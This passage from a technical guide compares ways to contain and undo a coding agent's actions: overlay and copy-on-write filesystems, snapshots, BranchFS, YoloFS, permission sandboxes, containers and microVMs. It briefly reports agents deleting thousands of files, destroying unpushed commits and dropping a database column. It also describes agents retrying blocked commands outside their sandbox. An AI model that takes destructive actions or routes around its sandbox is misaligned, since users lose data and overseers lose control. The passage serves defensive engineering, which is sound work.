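A copy-on-write filesystem can catch changes that a worktree misses, because every program, including the harness's editing tool, `sed` and a dependency's build script, has to go through the filesystem to edit, rename or delete a file. The filesystem writes the changes to a new place on the disk and leaves the old data where it was, while programs still work with one ordinary set of files.

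Union filesystems lay a private directory over the original one. Reflinks copy single files without duplicating their contents, and snapshots preserve a whole volume. Researchers have also built filesystems for agents, mainly because the older techniques handle renames and frequent checkpoints badly.

### OverlayFS: a writable layer over a read-only one

OverlayFS is the union filesystem built into Linux. It combines two directory trees and presents them as one. The lower tree holds the original files, and the upper tree starts out empty. For the phone-number task, the developer could set up an overlay like this:

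```
mount -t overlay overlay -o lowerdir=/home/dev/app,\
upperdir=/srv/agent/upper,workdir=/srv/agent/work /srv/agent/merged
```

The agent then works in `/srv/agent/merged`, where it finds all the project's files. When a program opens a file there, OverlayFS uses the upper tree's version if there is one and the lower tree's version otherwise. If a directory exists in both trees, OverlayFS merges the two lists of names. (`workdir` is an empty directory that OverlayFS needs for its own use.)

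OverlayFS never writes to the lower tree. When a program opens a lower file for writing, OverlayFS first copies the file to the upper tree, a step Brown calls "copy_up" in *Overlay Filesystem*. It creates any missing parent directories there, then a new file with the same owner, permissions and modification time, and copies the contents into it. From then on, reads and writes go directly to the copy.

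When the agent deletes a file, OverlayFS puts a marker called a whiteout in the upper tree under the file's name. The whiteout hides the lower version, which would still be visible if OverlayFS only removed the file from the upper tree. If the agent deletes a whole directory and creates a new one with the same name, OverlayFS marks the new directory as opaque, which hides the old directory's contents.

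To reject the agent's work, the developer unmounts the overlay and deletes the upper tree. Accepting it is harder because, as Wang and Zheng point out, OverlayFS has no operation for moving changes into the lower tree. A script has to copy the new files into the project and turn each whiteout into a real deletion.

Several overlays can share one lower tree as long as each has its own upper tree, so several agents can start from the same project. Containers share the files of a common image in the same way.

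A program can trigger a copy-up without changing a file's contents, by opening the file for both reading and writing or by changing its permissions. A recursive `chmod` could therefore copy every file in the project. The `metacopy` option postpones copying the contents until a program opens the file for writing, but Brown warns against using it with directories from an untrusted source.

According to Brown, developers also have to leave the original, or lower tree, unchanged while an overlay is using it. If someone changes it, the overlay won't crash, but its behavior is undefined. A developer who keeps editing the project while an agent works on an overlay of the same directory breaks this rule. Using a read-only snapshot of the project as the lower tree avoids the problem.

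### Reflinks: two files that share their blocks

A filesystem stores a file's contents in blocks, often of 4 KB each. Traditionally, each block belongs to one file. *Sharing Data Blocks*, written for the documentation of the Linux filesystem XFS, lists several reasons to let files share blocks, including that sharing postpones the work of copying a directory tree for as long as possible.

A copy made this way is called a reflink, or clone. XFS, Btrfs and ZFS support reflinks on Linux, and Apple's APFS supports them on Macs. On Linux, the user can request one with `cp --reflink=always source target`. Oracle's *Using Data Block Sharing to Copy Files* explains that Btrfs creates a new inode, the record that describes a file, and points it to the existing file's blocks. When a program later writes to either file, Btrfs copies the affected blocks, and the two files continue to share the rest.

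According to Btrfs' *Reflink*, a change to one reflinked file doesn't affect the other, whereas with a symbolic or hard link both names lead to the same data, so a write through one name also changes what the other shows. The mirror in the 48,000-file deletion contained junctions to the live project. If it had been made of reflink clones instead, on a filesystem that supports them, it would have taken up little extra space, and deleting it would have left the live files alone.

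A developer can clone an entire project with `cp -a --reflink=always app app-agent`. Unlike a new worktree, the clone includes `.env`, installed dependencies and uncommitted edits. The filesystem still has to create an inode for every file, so a project with a million tiny files takes longer to clone than a single large video.

However, while reflinks save space and time, they don't confine the agent to the clone. The clone has a different path from the original, so a script that contains the original's full path will still write to the original, and so will a program that follows a copied symbolic link pointing there. A sandbox that uses OverlayFS can prevent this by mounting the overlay at the project's usual path, so that both the script and the link lead to the overlay.

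A reflinked copy has to be on the same filesystem as the original because two filesystems can't share blocks. Before Linux 5.18, Btrfs also couldn't clone between two mount points of the same filesystem. According to Debian's *zfsconcepts*, ZFS can't clone encrypted blocks or blocks that haven't yet been written to disk. Newer versions of `cp` try to clone automatically, so users may get reflinks without asking for them.

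### Snapshots: copying a whole volume

Btrfs and ZFS can also preserve a whole volume at once. Btrfs divides a disk into subvolumes, which look like ordinary directories. A snapshot is a new subvolume that starts with the contents of an existing one. Btrfs' *Subvolumes* explains that creating a snapshot copies only the root of the tree that describes the files, so it is instantaneous once the filesystem has written out any pending changes. Btrfs bases its snapshots on a count of the references to each stretch of stored data.

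Btrfs snapshots are writable by default. ZFS snapshots are read-only, but the user can create a writable clone from one. ZFS won't delete a snapshot while a clone depends on it.

A developer can take a snapshot, let the coding agent work on the original and roll back if something goes wrong, or have the agent work on a writable copy of the snapshot. Only the second method leaves the original unchanged, so the agent's work can be undone by deleting the copy. Rolling back, like restoring a whole disk, discards all data changed since the snapshot, according to OpenZFS's *zfs-rollback.8*. By default, ZFS rolls back only to the latest snapshot, and to go further back the user has to destroy all later snapshots.

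A new snapshot takes almost no space, but it can grow as files are changed or deleted. Oracle's *Overview of ZFS Snapshots* explains that a snapshot still refers to old data and so prevents the filesystem from freeing it. If an agent deletes 50 GB of old build output from a volume with a snapshot, the disk stays as full as before until someone deletes the snapshot.

A Btrfs snapshot can also cover less than the user expects, because it leaves out any subvolumes nested inside the chosen one and shows an empty directory in place of each. If the whole system is in one subvolume, a rollback also reverts log files and databases, so system designers may deliberately put `/var`, where Linux usually keeps such data, in its own subvolume. A snapshot of the root subvolume then won't bring back a database that the agent has damaged.

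A snapshot is also not a backup, according to the Btrfs documentation. The snapshot and the original share blocks on one disk, so a failing disk or a careless use of `dd`, which can write directly to the disk and bypass the filesystem, can damage both.

### A 4 KB edit to a 1 GB file

Suppose the agent changes 4 KB in the middle of a 1 GB data file in the project and then renames the file. The table shows how much file data each technique must copy, ignoring small changes to names and other records. The figures are for an overlay on Ext4, a common Linux filesystem that doesn't support reflinks, and for the other two techniques using 4 KB blocks.

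| Technique | Edit 4 KB | Then rename the file | Rename without editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OverlayFS | 1 GB | Nothing more | 1 GB |
| Reflinked copy | 4 KB | Nothing more | Nothing |
| Writable snapshot | 4 KB | Nothing more | Nothing |

OverlayFS copies whole files, so changing one block of a file with about 250,000 blocks means copying all of them. With a reflink or a snapshot, the filesystem writes one new block and keeps sharing the others. Chris Mason, the creator of Btrfs, wrote that changing one block of a cloned 1 TB file uses only one block of new space (quoted in Lokier, 2009, *[PATCH 1/3] fs*).

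Once the agent has edited a file, the file is already in the upper tree, so OverlayFS can rename it there and leave a whiteout under the old name. If the agent renames a file it hasn't edited, OverlayFS has to copy it to the upper tree first, even though its contents haven't changed. Zhong and colleagues' test machine reads new data from its disk at about 0.5 GB per second, so renaming a 1 GB file, which is normally instant, would take at least two seconds.

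Renaming a directory can be worse. By default, OverlayFS refuses to rename a directory from the lower tree and returns the same error as for a move to another filesystem. The `mv` command then copies the directory and everything in it. The `redirect_dir` option avoids this, but Zhong and colleagues note that it is off by default and doesn't help with renaming single files.

If both trees are on one filesystem that supports reflinks, Linux can clone the file during the copy-up, which saves most of the time and disk space a full copy would take. Few source files are larger than a few tens of kilobytes, so copying them whole hardly matters. Whole-file copying is a problem mainly for databases, disk images and large data files.

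### The cost of a checkpoint after every command

An overlay stores the combined result of everything the agent has done. If the agent's fiftieth command goes wrong, discarding the upper tree also discards the changes made by the 49 good commands before it.

Software can create checkpoints by freezing the upper tree as another lower layer and putting a new, empty upper tree on top. DeltaBox, a research system that also restores running programs, stacks OverlayFS layers this way. But each checkpoint adds a layer, and OverlayFS may have to check every layer above the original to find a file the agent has never changed. Ordinary file operations therefore slow down as checkpoints accumulate.

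### BranchFS: several attempts, one winner

Wang and Zheng designed BranchFS, released in February 2026, for agents that try several solutions at once. Each attempt gets its own branch, which, unlike a git branch, covers all the files in a directory, including those that git ignores. BranchFS runs as an ordinary program through FUSE, a Linux interface for filesystems outside the kernel, so users don't need administrator rights.

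BranchFS stores each branch's changes in a delta layer, a directory that works like OverlayFS's upper tree. When the agent first modifies a file, BranchFS copies the whole file into the delta layer. It records deletions with markers called tombstones. To find a file, it looks in the current branch, then in the branch it was created from, and so on down to the original directory. If it finds a tombstone for the file on the way, it reports that the file doesn't exist.

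Wang and Zheng describe a cycle of three steps:

1. **Fork.** An agent creates several sibling branches from the same parent. The parent becomes read-only, so it can't change while they exist.
2. **Explore.** Each branch runs its own attempt without seeing the others' changes.
3. **Accept or abort.** If an attempt succeeds, BranchFS applies its deletions to the parent and then copies in its modified files. If it fails, BranchFS deletes the delta layer.

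When an agent accepts a branch, BranchFS invalidates all its siblings by increasing a counter on the parent. The siblings started from a version of the parent that no longer exists, so accepting one of them later could overwrite parts of the accepted changes. Any program that has mapped a file from a sibling into memory gets an error signal, which normally ends the program.

This rule avoids merge conflicts but wastes good work. If one agent fixes a bug and another speeds up a different part of the program, BranchFS can't combine their changes, whereas git usually could. The fastest attempt also may not be the best. Wang and Zheng's Python library partly solves the second problem with a mode that runs all the attempts and accepts the one with the highest score. But a program decides what to accept, so the user may not see the changes until they are already in the parent.

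Branches can also have their own branches. For example, an agent could try three strategies and two variants of each. Accepting a variant changes only the strategy it branched from, and the original project stays the same until the agent accepts a strategy.

In Wang and Zheng's measurements, creating a branch took about 0.3 milliseconds whether the directory held 100 files or 10,000, because BranchFS only creates an empty delta layer. Accepting changes took 0.3 ms for 1 KB of changes, 0.5 ms for 100 KB and 2.1 ms for 1 MB. These are medians of ten trials and exclude the command-line tool's startup time.

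BranchFS can't undo everything an agent does. If a symbolic link contains an absolute path to something outside the branch, an agent that writes through it changes the real file in the base, and aborting the branch won't restore that file. BranchFS also can't reverse network traffic or messages to other programs. Wang and Zheng propose holding those back until someone accepts the branch, but they have not built this.

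### YoloFS: contents stored apart from names

YoloFS also keeps an agent's changes separate from the base, but it covers the whole filesystem instead of one directory. Its command-line tool runs each of the agent's commands with YoloFS as the root directory, so even an absolute path leads to the protected version. YoloFS runs in the kernel, which makes it faster than a FUSE program but harder to install.

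OverlayFS is slow at renaming because its upper tree has to mirror the original's directories, so a file with a new name needs a copy in a new place. Zhong and colleagues separate a file's contents from its name by using three structures:

- **The flat file store** is a single directory that holds the contents of every file the agent has created or changed, under numbers instead of names.
- **The override tree** is a map in memory from names to contents. It can point a name to a numbered file in the store or to a place in the original filesystem, or mark the name as absent. Names without an entry lead to the original file as usual.
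- **The session journal** is a list, saved on disk, of every change to the override tree.

The researchers illustrate this with six operations on a directory `a` that contains the files `x`, `y` and `z`.

| Operation | What YoloFS does | Journal record |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Open `a/x` and empty it | Creates an empty file, number 1, and points `a/x` to it | Stage |
| 2. Write to the open file | Writes to file 1 | None |
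| 3. Delete `a/y` | Marks `a/y` as absent | Delete |
| 4. Rename `a/x` to `a/y` | Points `a/y` to file 1 and marks `a/x` as absent | Rename |
| 5. Create a directory `c` | Creates an empty directory, number 2, and points `c` to it | Stage |
| 6. Rename `a` to `c/b` | Points `c/b` to the original directory `a`, moves the entries for `x` and `y` with it, and marks `a` as absent | Rename |

The agent now sees a directory `c/b` containing `y`, with its new contents, and `z`. On the disk, `a` still contains the original `x`, `y` and `z`. The last operation would have copied nothing even if `a` had held 100 GB.

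At the end of the session, YoloFS replays the journal and shows the user which files the agent added, changed, deleted or renamed. If the user rejects the changes, it empties the map, the store and the journal. If the user accepts them, it applies them to the real files. In the example, it moves the directory, replaces `y` and deletes `x`.

The user may have edited one of the same files in the meantime. A 2005 system by Sun and colleagues checked for such conflicts before merging. Zhong and colleagues leave conflicts between sessions to other tools, so the user should look for them during the review.

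### Moving between saved states

By default, YoloFS takes a snapshot after every command by adding a marker to the journal and starting a new generation of files. If the agent then opens a file that has already changed for writing, YoloFS puts the new version in a new file in the store and keeps the old one. The override tree describes only the current state, so finding a file takes no longer after 500 snapshots than after one.

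To return to a snapshot, which the researchers call traveling, the tool rebuilds the earlier map from the journal and loads it into the kernel, without erasing anything. Suppose an agent tries one repair, decides it was a mistake, travels back and tries another, then finds that the first was right. It can return to the end of the first attempt and continue from there, and the journal still contains the second attempt if the user wants to look at it. A ZFS rollback doesn't allow this because it discards the later state.

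YoloFS keeps its map simple by copying whole files, as OverlayFS does, but this uses more disk space. The 4 KB edit to a 1 GB file still takes up 1 GB. Because each snapshot protects the previous version, ten commands that each edit that file could leave ten full copies in the store, while block-based snapshots would need only about ten blocks.

### Permission for reads that can't be undone

A rollback can't undo the leak of a password, so YoloFS also lets users set rules for individual paths, which it checks before giving a program access. The rules are `allow`, `read-only`, `deny`, `ask` and `write-ask`, which permits reading but asks before any write. A rule for a directory covers everything inside it unless a more specific rule applies.

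When a program tries to access a path marked `ask`, YoloFS pauses the program and shows the user its name, the path and the operation. The user can answer for this access alone or save the answer as a rule. If nobody answers in time, YoloFS denies access. In the earlier `cargo build` example, the user would see a request to read the SSH key, not just a routine build command. Only the user can change the rules, so the agent can't approve its own requests.

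The rule applies to the file whichever program opens it, so the agent can't get around the rule by using `cat` or Python. But the rule doesn't control what happens to the contents afterward. If the user lets the agent read `.env`, perhaps to run the application, YoloFS won't stop the agent from sending the passwords in that file over the network.

### How much speed do they cost?

The most direct comparison comes from Zhong and colleagues, who built one of the systems they compared. They read and wrote a 1 GB file in 4 KB pieces, after placing it in the area where each system keeps its changes. The table shows how much faster or slower each system was than plain Ext4. "Cached" means the data was already in memory.

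| Test | YoloFS | OverlayFS | BranchFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential read from disk | 0% | +1% | −3% |
| Sequential read, cached | +1% | −23% | −62% |
| Sequential write | −2% | −15% | −85% |
| Random read from disk | −2% | 0% | −17% |
| Random read, cached | 0% | −19% | −93% |
| Random write | −1% | −12% | −84% |

Wang and Zheng got much better results for BranchFS, but under different conditions, using a 50 MB file and 64 KB pieces. BranchFS read at 19% of native speed in its ordinary mode and at 82% in a mode that lets the kernel read unmodified files directly. That mode shouldn't help in the other test, where the file had been modified. BranchFS wrote about 10% faster than the native filesystem because it ignores requests to force data onto the disk until someone accepts the branch. A power cut before then could destroy recent work.

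Zhong and colleagues also overwrote ten files repeatedly and took a snapshot each time. As the snapshots accumulated, OverlayFS and BranchFS took longer to create files and to read untouched ones, while YoloFS did not. OverlayFS stopped working at about 50 snapshots because the list of layers was too long for the mount command. Programs may be able to avoid that limit by adding layers through a newer interface, which according to Brown has been available since Linux 6.8, the version used in the test. The slowdown from searching many layers would remain.

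The last test imitated a developer's work on the Linux kernel. The researchers applied a series of patches, rebuilt the kernel after each one and finally accepted all the changes. YoloFS kept up with Ext4 until the end, when it took 3.5 extra seconds to accept more than 100,000 files. OverlayFS took 18% longer than YoloFS, partly because the researchers had to mount it again for every snapshot. Someone who only wants to discard or keep a whole session would avoid the remounting delay. BranchFS added more than two minutes to a 20-second build, then hit a bug and couldn't continue.

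Wang and Zheng argue that BranchFS is fast enough because an agent spends between 100 milliseconds and 10 seconds waiting for each reply from the model. This is reasonable for a few edits to source files, but a large build handles many thousands of files without waiting for the model, so the delay BranchFS adds is noticeable. For a single session on a project without huge files, OverlayFS is probably enough, and it is already part of Linux. YoloFS has a clearer advantage when the agent needs to undo one command at a time.

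### The six effects under an overlay

Suppose the developer had put an overlay over the whole filesystem before asking the agent to remove the phone-number field, and then discarded the upper tree. (If the home directory were on a separate partition, it would need an overlay of its own.)

The edit to the source file (effect 1) would be gone. So would the change to `.env` (effect 2), even if the agent had reached the file through a symbolic link, because the link's target would also be under the overlay. The package cache (effect 3) would also return to its earlier state, which neither a worktree nor a copy of the project could achieve.

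The database column (effect 4) is still missing if the database server runs on the host, because that server writes to its files without going through the overlay. Running a server inside the overlay would make this effect reversible, but the developer would first have to stop the host's server or give the new one a separate copy of the data, because two servers shouldn't work from the same files and OverlayFS doesn't allow changes to the lower tree.

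The development server (effect 5) keeps running and may prevent the developer from unmounting the overlay until they stop it. The email (effect 6) is still in the recipient's inbox.

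## What can permission sandboxes, containers and virtual machines undo?

An overlay can undo an agent's changes to files, but it leaves the agent's programs running. Harness makers and cloud companies offer environments that cover more of the computer. They call nearly all of these environments sandboxes, but what a user can undo differs greatly from one to another.

A permission sandbox limits which files and network addresses a command can use. It undoes nothing by itself, because the command works on the real files. Deleting a container or a virtual machine undoes every change stored inside it. But many products give the agent direct access to the real project by default, and changes made there remain.

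### Permission sandboxes write to the real files

Permission sandboxes keep no earlier version of a file to restore, because they either block a write or let it through to the real file. Harnesses build them from tools that the operating system provides. On Linux, Landlock lets a program give up access to certain files, for itself and for every program it starts. Bubblewrap gives a program a view of the filesystem in which some directories are missing and others are read-only. Some harnesses add seccomp, a Linux filter that blocks risky requests to the kernel. Macs have Seatbelt, which checks a program's operations against a list of rules.

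Zhong and colleagues compared the sandboxes of six harnesses. The table updates their comparison with the makers' current documentation.

| Harness | Are shell commands sandboxed by default? | Main tools | If the sandbox blocks a command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | Bubblewrap; Seatbelt on Macs | The agent may retry it outside the sandbox |
| Codex | Yes | Bubblewrap and seccomp; Seatbelt on Macs | The agent asks for approval to run it outside |
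| Cursor | Yes, in the recommended mode | Landlock and seccomp; Seatbelt on Macs | The agent may rerun it outside after a classifier reviews it |
| Gemini CLI | No | Docker or another container system; Seatbelt on Macs | The harness asks the user for extra permissions for that run |
| Copilot in VS Code | No | Bubblewrap | It can fall back to running outside |
| OpenCode | It has no sandbox | None | Does not apply |

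According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex can by default write only to the workspace (the project and temporary directories), and its commands have no network access. It also can't write to `.git`, which makes some mistakes easier to undo. With this protection, the recursive delete that destroyed at least 76 of a Claude Code user's unpushed commits would have removed the source files but not the history, so the user could have restored everything they had committed.

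Codex's defaults also depend on whether git can restore the files. It recommends letting the agent write to a folder under version control, but only read any other folder. OpenAI advises users to start with no uncommitted changes and to commit often, so they can roll back in small steps. Users can then use git to undo whatever damage the sandbox doesn't prevent, except in ignored files.

Other harnesses leave more of `.git` open so the agent can commit. Cursor's *Run Modes* lists git's hooks and configuration among the paths Cursor protects. According to Anthropic, when Claude Code runs in a worktree, its sandbox permits writes to the main repository's shared `.git` directory, except for the hooks and configuration. A sandboxed agent there could still delete the user's branches. Codex, by contrast, makes the shared directory read-only even from a worktree. The code editor Zed also blocks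 writes to `.git` by default, and its agents can't request an exception.

### Commands that leave the sandbox

When Claude Code's sandbox blocks legitimate work, such as installing a package that needs a cache in the user's home directory, the agent may retry the command with the sandbox turned off.

In Claude Code's manual mode, the user has to approve the retry. But Anthropic warns that a saved rule allowing a command also allows it to run outside the sandbox, so a user who once chose to stop being asked about `npm install` may never learn that it ran with full access. In the mode that skips permission prompts, the retry runs without approval.

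Since May 2026, Cursor has recommended a mode in which a small language model reviews these reruns and any commands that can't use the sandbox. Cursor acknowledges that the model can allow a command the user would have blocked.

Claude Code also runs commands unsandboxed if the sandbox can't start, for example because Bubblewrap isn't installed, and it always does so on native Windows. Users need two separate settings to turn off the retries and this fallback. Even then, the sandbox covers only shell commands. The agent's editing tools, hooks and any local MCP servers (programs that give an agent extra tools) run outside it. Anthropic's *Sandbox environments* says that this sandbox alone is not enough for fully unattended work.

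A permission sandbox can leave changes of its own. On Windows, Gemini CLI's native sandbox lowers the security label on the files and directories it needs to write to. According to Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI*, the labels stay lowered after the session ends, and the user has to reset them by hand.

### What a container throws away

A container gives its programs a private view of the computer through namespaces, a feature of the Linux kernel. A mount namespace has its own arrangement of directories. A process namespace has its own list of running programs, so a program inside can't see or stop the ones outside. A network namespace has its own addresses and ports, so two agents in separate containers can both run a server on port 3000. All containers on a host share its kernel.

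A container's files come from an image, a stack of read-only layers that typically holds a small Linux system and the tools a project needs. When Docker, the most widely used container software, starts a container, it adds an empty writable layer on top, usually with OverlayFS. If the agent installs a package or deletes a system program, the change goes into that layer. Docker keeps the layer when the container stops and removes it when the container is deleted. A new container from the same image starts without the agent's changes.

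Two common options send writes elsewhere, as in this example:

```
docker run -it --name agent \
  -v /home/dev/app:/work \
  -v app-data:/var/lib/postgresql \
  agent-image
```

The first `-v` option creates a bind mount, which makes the host directory `/home/dev/app` visible as `/work` inside the container. If the agent deletes a file in `/work`, it deletes the developer's file. The second option attaches a named volume, which is storage that Docker manages separately from any container. When the developer runs `docker rm agent`, Docker deletes the writable layer, but the agent's changes to the project and the volume remain.

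Developers put databases in named volumes so that the data survives when they replace a container, but this also preserves the agent's mistakes. If the agent drops a column and the developer recreates the container, the new container attaches the same volume and the column is still missing. Deleting the volume would delete the rest of the data too, so the developer needs a copy made before the session to undo the change.

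Agents are usually given access to a project through a bind mount. Gemini CLI's container mounts the current directory at the same path it has on the host. Dev containers, which VS Code and similar editors manage, also mount the project. Google's sandbox protects the rest of the computer, and Google lists preventing accidental data loss among its benefits, but the agent can still delete the project.

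Stronger isolation doesn't make a mistaken deletion easier to undo. Gemini CLI can run its container under gVisor, which handles the container's requests in a separate kernel that runs as an ordinary program. Google calls this the strongest isolation it offers, but the project is still mounted in the container, so deleted files are lost just as permanently.

Another risky mount is the Docker socket, the file through which programs control Docker on the host. Agents may need it to build images or start a test database, but Docker's *Isolation layers* warns that mounting it would give the agent full access to the user's environment. The agent could start a second container with any host directory mounted in it, or delete the developer's other containers and volumes, and deleting the agent's own container would not undo any of this.

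### Are containers better than permission sandboxes?

Docker's *A New Approach for Coding Agent Safety* (2025) argues that operating-system sandboxes are the wrong long-term design. They restrict the agent's process without giving it the environment it needs, so the agent keeps prompting users for permission to access the host to install packages and run code.

Docker has a commercial interest here because it sells the alternative, but Zhong and colleagues found the same problem in their reports. A container also lets package installation be undone, whereas a permission sandbox can only block the installation or allow it on the host.

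Docker's first release ran agents in containers with the working directory bind-mounted, so their edits and deletions changed the real project files directly and were no easier to undo. To make those changes reversible as well, the developer has to copy or clone the project into the container and leave out the writable mount.

### Docker Sandboxes and the three ways to supply a project

Docker has since moved its sandboxes from containers to microVMs. Each microVM has its own kernel, so a program that takes over that kernel still has to get past the hypervisor, the software that separates virtual machines from the host.

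The separate kernel improves containment but makes little difference to which files the user can restore. Each sandbox also has its own Docker Engine, the service that builds images and runs containers, and this helps more with undo. The agent can start a database in a container without using the host's Docker, and deleting the sandbox deletes the database, its volume and the agent's images.

The command for deleting a sandbox is `sbx rm`. Its effect on the project depends on how the user supplied the project.

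| | No mount | Direct mount | Clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the agent edits | The microVM's own disk | The real project directory | A private git clone inside the microVM |
| When its edits reach the host's project | When the user pulls commits that the agent has pushed | Immediately | When the user fetches and merges its commits |
| What `sbx rm` deletes | All project files in the sandbox, including unpushed commits | None of the project | The clone, including commits nobody has fetched or pushed |
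| What survives | Pushed commits | Every edit, deletion and new file | The original project and any commits the user has merged |

By default, `sbx run claude` mounts the current directory, while `sbx create claude` mounts no project. With `sbx run claude`, the virtual machine therefore doesn't protect the project files, which are probably the ones the user cares about most. Docker also starts Gemini without approval prompts inside its sandboxes, reasoning that the sandbox provides the isolation. If the project is mounted directly, neither a prompt nor a copy protects it.

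A direct mount can also expose files outside the project. Docker doesn't follow symbolic links that lead out of the mounted directory, but if a project file is hard-linked to a file elsewhere, an agent that edits one can change both. The package manager pnpm can hard-link a project's dependencies to a store that projects share, so an agent that patches a dependency could alter the copy that other projects use.

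As with a worktree, a git hook that the agent adds can run on the host at the user's next commit, even after the sandbox is gone. Hooks don't appear in `git diff`, so Docker tells users to check them separately.

### How clone mode works

When the user starts a sandbox with `--clone`, Docker mounts the repository inside the microVM as read-only and makes a private clone of it. The agent edits and commits in the clone. Docker also adds the clone to the host's repository as a git remote, a named source of commits. Docker's *Use Git with sandboxes* gives commands like these for reviewing and keeping the work:

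```
git fetch sandbox-phone
git diff main..sandbox-phone/drop-phone
git checkout -b drop-phone sandbox-phone/drop-phone
```

The first command copies the agent's commits to the host without changing the user's files or branches. The second shows what the agent changed, and the third creates a local branch from its work.

The agent can't delete the user's branches or stashed changes because the sandbox's repository shares no writable data with the user's, as a worktree would. But the agent's commits exist only in the sandbox until someone fetches or pushes them, unlike commits made in a worktree.

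Fetched work may still be lost, because `sbx rm` removes the git remote from the user's repository, and git normally deletes its remote-tracking branches too. Before deleting the sandbox, the user should create a local branch, as in the third command, or merge the work. Uncommitted edits must be committed before the fetch, since `git fetch` transfers only commits.

A git clone also leaves out ignored files and uncommitted changes. The agent can still read them, including the passwords in `.env`, through the read-only mount and copy what it needs. Docker points out that clone mode keeps the agent from modifying the repository but not from inspecting it.

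Docker also supports combining a microVM with a worktree. The user creates a worktree on the host and mounts only that directory in the sandbox. Git doesn't work there, for the same reason it fails in a container with only a worktree mounted, so the user has to make the commits. But the agent can't touch the shared history, and the user can see the agent's edits in their own editor and discard them by removing the worktree and the sandbox.

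### What a sandbox keeps between sessions

According to Docker's *Architecture*, a Docker Sandbox keeps its installed packages, images and agent history until the user deletes it, even if the user stops it first. This saves setup time, but if the agent breaks its Python installation, the installation will still be broken after a restart. Deleting the sandbox would fix that, but it would also discard every other change since the user created it.

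Docker can save a sandbox's filesystem as a snapshot so that users can move the sandbox between environments. The snapshot leaves out host mounts and the volumes that clone mode uses, so a user who relied on it as a checkpoint would get back the installed tools but not the agent's copy of the project.

Fly.io, a cloud hosting company, offers Linux virtual machines called Sprites, which keep their files between sessions and let users save a checkpoint and restore it later. A developer could let the agent spend an hour installing tools, then save a checkpoint. If the next step goes wrong, the developer could push any commits worth keeping and then restore the checkpoint.

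A virtual machine with no mounted project can still affect the host through services that connect them. For example, Docker's sandboxes can write text to the host's clipboard, and local MCP servers run on the host. If one of those servers edits a file there, deleting the sandbox won't undo the edit.

### Cloud agents that return a branch

A cloud agent works on a machine that its provider runs, so its shell commands can't damage the user's laptop. The user sends it a task and gets back a branch or a pull request (a proposal to merge a branch).

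Anthropic runs each cloud session of Claude Code in an isolated virtual machine. The agent normally gets the project from GitHub, but a user who starts the session from the command line can upload a local repository instead. The user's GitHub token stays outside the machine. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that when the agent pushes its work, a proxy adds the token only after checking that the push goes only to the configured branch. The agent therefore can't use that connection to overwrite the main branch, and the user can reject its work by deleting the branch it pushed to.

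GitHub and OpenAI offer similar services. GitHub (2026) announced temporary Linux sandboxes for Copilot, which users start with `copilot --cloud`. Codex's cloud version uses containers managed by OpenAI. During setup, the container can download dependencies and use secrets the user has configured. OpenAI removes the secrets before the agent starts, and the agent works offline by default.

Pushing a branch can have effects outside the sandbox. Many repositories run automatic jobs after each push, and the agent may have edited the files that define those jobs. If one of the jobs carries out a deployment, deleting the branch won't reverse it.

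### The options compared

Permission sandboxes add almost no startup overhead because the harness only has to launch an ordinary process with restrictions. Google describes a container's overhead as minimal after the first build. Docker says its microVMs use more resources than containers because each one needs a virtual machine and a Docker Engine. The microVMs also don't share images, so five sandboxes may store the same image five times.

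| Environment | Kernel | Where writes go | What deletion undoes | Start-up cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission sandbox | Host's | Real files, where the rules permit it | Nothing | Almost none |
| Container with the project copied in | Host's | The container's writable layer | All changes to files in the container; its programs also stop | Low once the image is on the machine, plus the time to copy |
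| Container with a bind mount or named volume | Host's | The host directory or volume for those paths, and the writable layer for the rest | Everything except changes to the mounted paths | Low once the image is on the machine |
| MicroVM | Its own | A virtual disk, except for mounted host directories | Everything except changes to mounted directories | Higher, because it has to start a kernel and system services |
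| Cloud agent's machine | Depends on the provider | The provider's storage | Everything on the machine, but not pushed commits | Creating the machine, fetching the project and installing dependencies |

### Removing the phone-number field in a container

The developer with the phone-number task could run the agent in a container and delete the container afterward. The table compares a direct mount of the project with a clone inside the container. In both cases the package cache is in the writable layer, and the agent can reach the database on the host. The developer has copied `.env` into the clone.

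| Effect | After deleting a container with a direct mount | After deleting a container with a clone |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Edited source file | The edit remains, though git has the last committed version | Undone |
| 2. Overwritten `.env` | The old contents are lost | Undone |
| 3. Changed package cache | Undone | Undone |
| 4. Dropped database column | Still missing | Still missing |
| 5. Running development server | Stopped | Stopped |
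| 6. Sent email | Still in the recipient's inbox | Still in the recipient's inbox |

The direct mount reverses effects 3 and 5. Deleting a plain copy of the project reverses only effects 1 and 2, and a clone inside a container reverses all four.

A container makes the database easier to protect than a worktree or an overlay does. A development `.env` often gives the database's address as `localhost`, which inside a container normally means the container itself. The agent's attempt to drop the column would then fail, unless the developer had connected the container to the host's network or changed the address. If the application needs a database to run, the agent can start one inside the container and fill it with test data. Deleting the container also deletes that database, unless its files are in a named volume.

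## Can running programs be rolled back together with their files?

Deleting a container stops every program in it, which suits a user who wants to discard the whole session. A user who wants to go back three commands and carry on needs the programs that were running at that point to be running again. Several tools can save a running program and restore it later, but making its memory match the files on the disk is harder.

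### Why memory and files have to match

Suppose the phone-number application is written in Python and has a development server running. Python reads a source file when a program first imports it, then keeps the result in memory and normally doesn't look at the file again. The agent removes the phone number from `models.py` and restarts the server, which loads the new version. The user then rolls back the files. `models.py` contains the phone number again, but the server is still running the version without it. If the agent now tests the application, it will find a bug that isn't in the code and may try to fix it. (Many development servers restart when a source file changes, but an ordinary Python process doesn't.)

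Rolling back only the memory fails too. Suppose the server returns to its state before the edit, with the old `models.py` in memory, but the disk keeps the agent's changes. When someone first opens the contact form, the server imports `forms.py`, which the agent has rewritten to work without a phone number. The server is then running the new `forms.py` with the old `models.py`.

Most coding agents' own checkpoints can't prevent this because, according to *Safe to Resume?*, they generally leave out the memory of running programs.

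How much it matters to restore running programs depends on the task. In *Crab*, Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026) replayed tasks that agents had already solved, with one crash at a random point, and restored the conversation and files but not the running programs. On SWE-bench, where agents fix reported bugs in real projects, every task still succeeded. On Terminal-Bench, a set of varied command-line jobs, only 28% succeeded with Claude Code and 42% with another agent, iFlow. When the researchers also restored the programs, every task succeeded.

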